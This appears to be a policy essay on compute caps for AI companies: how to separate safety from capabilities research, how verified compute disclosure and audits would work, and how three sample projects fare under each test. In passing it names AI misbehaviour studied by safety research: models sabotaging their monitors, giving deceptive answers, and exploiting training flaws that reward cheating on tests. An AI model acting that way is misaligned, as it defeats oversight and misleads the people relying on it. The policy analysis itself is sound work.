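Capabilities research makes AI models more able, while safety research makes them more trustworthy, or easier to understand and correct. One project can do both. For example, a model that stops inventing facts is safer and also sells better. Under a pace limit, this overlap gives companies a reason to relabel their work, because every project that counts as safety research leaves more room under the limit for capabilities research. A researcher can honestly describe a mixed project by whichever effect the rule favours.

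### How a safety method became a product

Training from human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements. People picked the better of two attempts at a task, a second program learned to predict their choices, and the system then practised until it scored well with that program. The researchers were trying to address a safety problem, which is that people often cannot write down exactly what they want, and a system that pursues a badly written goal can do harm.

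Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT, which helped start the commercial race that pace limits would slow.

The same stage of training now serves both safety and capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. An auditor examining such a training job could not classify it as only safety work or only capabilities work.

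A regulator who exempted safety research in 2017 would have exempted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made models much more useful. Restricting the method as capabilities research would have held back a technique that companies still use to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

### Current cases

Some work is easy to classify. Training a larger model is capabilities research, and testing whether an existing model would sabotage its monitors is safety research.

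The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built are harder to classify. Making a model less deceptive is clearly safety research, but their agents did it by raising a benchmark score. If someone replaced the deception benchmark with a programming benchmark, much the same system could look for ways to make models better at programming.

Even tests for dangerous abilities may speed up capabilities research. The forum post *What's the deal with evals* argues that such tests contribute to the race because developers enjoy watching a number go up, and each new test gives them another number to raise. This effect is indirect and hard to measure. A rule that counted this effect against research could exempt almost no safety work, since, as the post concedes, everything worth doing is "at least a little dual use".

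### A deliberately broad definition

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 definition of capabilities research includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it is mixed with safety research. It mainly covers experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit that the definition is not crisp and has many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use exempt compute to make large capability gains.

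The table sets out their example company's full allocation, including idle compute, before and after reallocation.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer work that the company later trains on also counts as capabilities, which brings the totals to 66% before and 20% after. The company would still have to cut its capabilities compute by another quarter to meet a 15% cap.

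In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for the definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress, it must still work when companies change their activities to escape it, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety and keep serving customers, which spreads access to AI and knowledge of what it can do.

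They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They would also largely ignore activities that use very little compute, so that auditors don't have to argue over small tests.

Giving preference for an exemption to work that only improves safety is easier to defend under a compute cap than under a ban, because a cap leaves some room for mixed work, which improves both safety and capabilities. Mixed work also tends to pay for itself, because customers want models that are honest and follow instructions. Work that only improves safety has no such customers, so it needs the exemption more. The drawback is that a company might drop a useful mixed project in favour of one that improves capabilities more.

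If auditors found the line between safety and capabilities research too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider counting narrow safety work as capabilities too, which would end the exemption. After reallocation, the example company uses 30% of its compute for safety and capabilities research combined, so a 15% cap would force it to halve that share.

### Verified compute disclosure, step by step

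Applying any of these definitions requires checking what a company's chips are doing. The AI Futures Project proposes doing this through verified compute allocation disclosure.

The company records every job in a database and measures it in hours of chip use. Larsen and Dean want each entry for a research job to list the job's owner, chip type, time, code and datasets, as well as any jobs or AI agents it started and any agent that started it. For customer work, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the results feed into training. It also includes the conversation, unless the customer has arranged for the company to keep no data.

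AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, broken equipment and new equipment not yet in use.

A new chip does more computation per hour than an old one, so the company converts all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose research and customers each use 1,000 chip-hours, but the research chips are three times as fast. Research then accounts for half the chip-hours but 75% of the compute.

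Lifland explains that an outside auditor must establish both that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and that it uses no other compute elsewhere. Other limits need the same check. For example, an auditor enforcing a waiting period must also know that no unseen chips are running the restricted model.

The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, with the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry a penalty. They would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires and later move to financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability.

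If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the exempt compute, a sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of missing them all. If they used only 2%, the chance would be 55%. Over a year of fortnightly reports, that chance would fall to almost zero if the mislabelling continued. But readers could catch a mislabelled project in the sample only if they could recognise it from its description.

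Anthropic has voluntarily begun to disclose how it allocates its compute, with a snapshot in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has agreed to admit would monitor such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the safety estimate covers 13–20 July, a single week that may not be typical.

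### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to defeat it. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures, even under significant pressure. They don't specify in their summary of the audit plan what the 6% is a percentage of. It probably means six percentage points of a company's total compute, since the disclosures state every figure as a share of that total, but it could also mean 6% of the reported figure.

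The table shows what each reading would mean for a company that reports exactly 15%. The last column again uses Ryan Greenblatt's equation, and compares this company with one that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research.

| Meaning of the error | Largest true share | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15% | 52% |
| 6% of the reported figure | 15.9% | 53% |
| Six points of total compute | 21% | 61% |

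Even the larger error would leave most of the slowdown in place. To make sure the true figure stayed within 15%, a regulator could set the reported limit at 9%, but an honest company would then have 40% less compute for capabilities research than the regulator intended.

An error of six points undermines the exemption much more, because it is larger than the 4% of compute that the example company first gives to research with little effect on capabilities, and more than half of the 11% it gives afterwards. An audit this accurate could confirm that a company had cut capabilities research sharply, but not that it was doing much safety research.

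### Other places to draw the line

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule restricts AI research according to which model is used, so the auditor can check the company's logs instead of judging a researcher's purpose. The auditor must still decide whether a model was helping with AI research or doing something else, such as answering a customer's question. The rule's main weakness is that it also denies new AI assistants to safety researchers. Exempting them would require the auditor to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

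Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the results. The group expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and expects companies to know far more about it than any regulator. Publication discourages a company from counting capabilities research toward the minimum, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. The auditor mainly has to check that the company published its results and code.

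This test fails where safety research depends on secrets. A company might study a less relevant substitute for its production code because results from testing the real code would reveal it. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an auditor to let them withhold more, but the auditor would ensure that any capabilities progress was published. Publication also lets every company, including those outside the limit, use a discovery that speeds up AI.

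**An auditor could approve or reject each project** after reading its proposal. This is the only test that can consider details such as whether a team will keep its method away from the next commercial model. The AI Futures Project describes a version in which auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. If the gains were large, the regulator would adjust the share of compute reserved for safety.

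Approval is slow, and it relies on an auditor who knows less than the applicant. The 2014 pause on virus research worked this way, and the shortest wait was about two months. Approval would also have to cover a series of experiments at once, since Chen and colleagues' agents made roughly 150 attempts at each problem.

The law could reserve a fixed minimum share of resources for safety research. Gan cites two earlier versions of this idea. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured to alignment over four years. In 2024, a group of researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its pledge in May 2024, and a legal minimum would be harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge.

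These percentages have different bases, so they are easy to misread. Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, safety and capabilities research together initially use 68% of all compute, so 6% of research compute would be about 4% of the total, and a third would be about 23%. The AI Futures Project proposes starting at about 5% of all compute and later rising to perhaps 25%, which would be around six times Anthropic's July level if Anthropic spends a similar share of its compute on research as in the example.

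A minimum share protects safety research when a company is short of compute. But it sets only how much the company devotes to safety, so a separate test is needed to decide which work qualifies, and it cannot ensure that the work is good. Starting with a low share is a sensible answer to the problem of deciding what qualifies. The AI Futures Project wants the starting share to be low enough that the public would be no worse off if companies effectively used all of it for capabilities.

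A higher share needs more care because safety research may also advance capabilities. The group's own model assumes that 25% of compute spent on safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capabilities research, though nobody has measured the real figure. If the company's direct share is also 5%, this spillover doubles the effective total, which would make progress about 37% faster under Greenblatt's equation. Gan likewise finds that committing early to a fixed allocation has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

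IFP's plan would list the risky kinds of automated AI research and leave everything else unrestricted, so safety researchers would not have to prove that their work was harmless. But lists go out of date, as the chemical weapons treaty's did, and AI methods change faster than nerve agents do. IFP wants the government to consult AI companies and outside evaluators before it draws up the list. Until the list exists, nobody can be confident how it would classify a particular project.

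A regulator could limit measured results, which would avoid the need to sort research into safety and capabilities. Kaplan describes a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Safety research that left the loss unchanged would need no exemption. But later training also leaves the loss unchanged, so a limit on loss alone would miss gains from the stage that teaches models to write code.

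### Three projects under each test

The first project is an interpretability study, which examines a model's inner workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity that appear when an existing model gives a false answer that contradicts information it has. Monitors could use these patterns to detect deception. The study might also show why the model fails at some kinds of arithmetic, which would help developers improve the model.

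The second is a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) presents this as the first of four steps towards AI that does not go rogue, starting with situations where going rogue is not a real option. Customers would also pay for models that follow instructions more reliably.

The third is an AI tool that looks for flaws in the code a company uses to train its models. One flaw might reward a model for cheating on a test. Another might waste a tenth of the company's chips, and fixing it would speed up every later training run.

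The entries in the table are judgements based on the general wording of each proposal.

| Test | Interpretability study | Instruction-following method | Tool for finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any effect on capabilities | Exempt unless it helps improve models | Counts as capabilities | Counts as capabilities |
| Nine-month rule, no carve-out | Allowed with older AI assistants | Allowed with older AI assistants | Allowed only if the tool runs on an older model |
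| Published results | Exempt | Exempt, but competitors get the method | Hard to publish without revealing the code |
| Approval of each project | Probably approved | Reviewers may well disagree | Perhaps approved for safety flaws only |
| 5% minimum share | Can count | Can count | Can count |
| IFP's list | Probably not listed | Depends on how much of the work is automated | The most likely of the three to be listed |

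The tests give the most consistent results for the interpretability study, although its classification could change halfway through. If the team discovers how to improve the model's arithmetic, the follow-up work would be capabilities research under Larsen and Dean's definition. The project would stay exempt if the team published the discovery, but everyone would then have access to it.

The definitions differ most on the instruction-following method. Under the broad definition, work on the method counts against the cap because it makes models more useful, but the same work would be exempt if published. A company would then have to choose between keeping the method to itself and using exempt compute to develop it. A regulator would learn something from that choice, because a company that refuses to publish probably expects a commercial advantage.

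The nine-month rule depends least on a project's purpose. A team could use an older assistant to develop the instruction-following method and then apply it to the newest model, since the newest model would be the subject of the research, not a helper. The flaw-finding tool would have to run on an older model even if it looked only for flaws that reward cheating, so the rule could delay fixing a dangerous mistake.

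Project approval seems to suit this tool best, because an auditor could permit a search for safety flaws and exclude changes that only save compute. But the same search would probably also find ways to save compute, and a company that learns it is wasting chips is unlikely to continue. The auditor could count the tool as capabilities research but allow urgent safety repairs outside the limit, with a record of each one.

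A regulator could combine the tests by exempting published safety research up to 5% of a company's compute and counting all other mixed work as capabilities. The interpretability study would qualify. The instruction-following method would be exempt if published and would otherwise use part of the company's 15%, while the flaw-finding tool would normally come under the cap. If all of the exempt 5% turned out to advance capabilities, a company at the cap would have an effective share of 20%, for a speed-up of about 14% by Greenblatt's equation. The regulator could raise the exempt share once published results showed that the work was improving safety more than it was speeding up AI.
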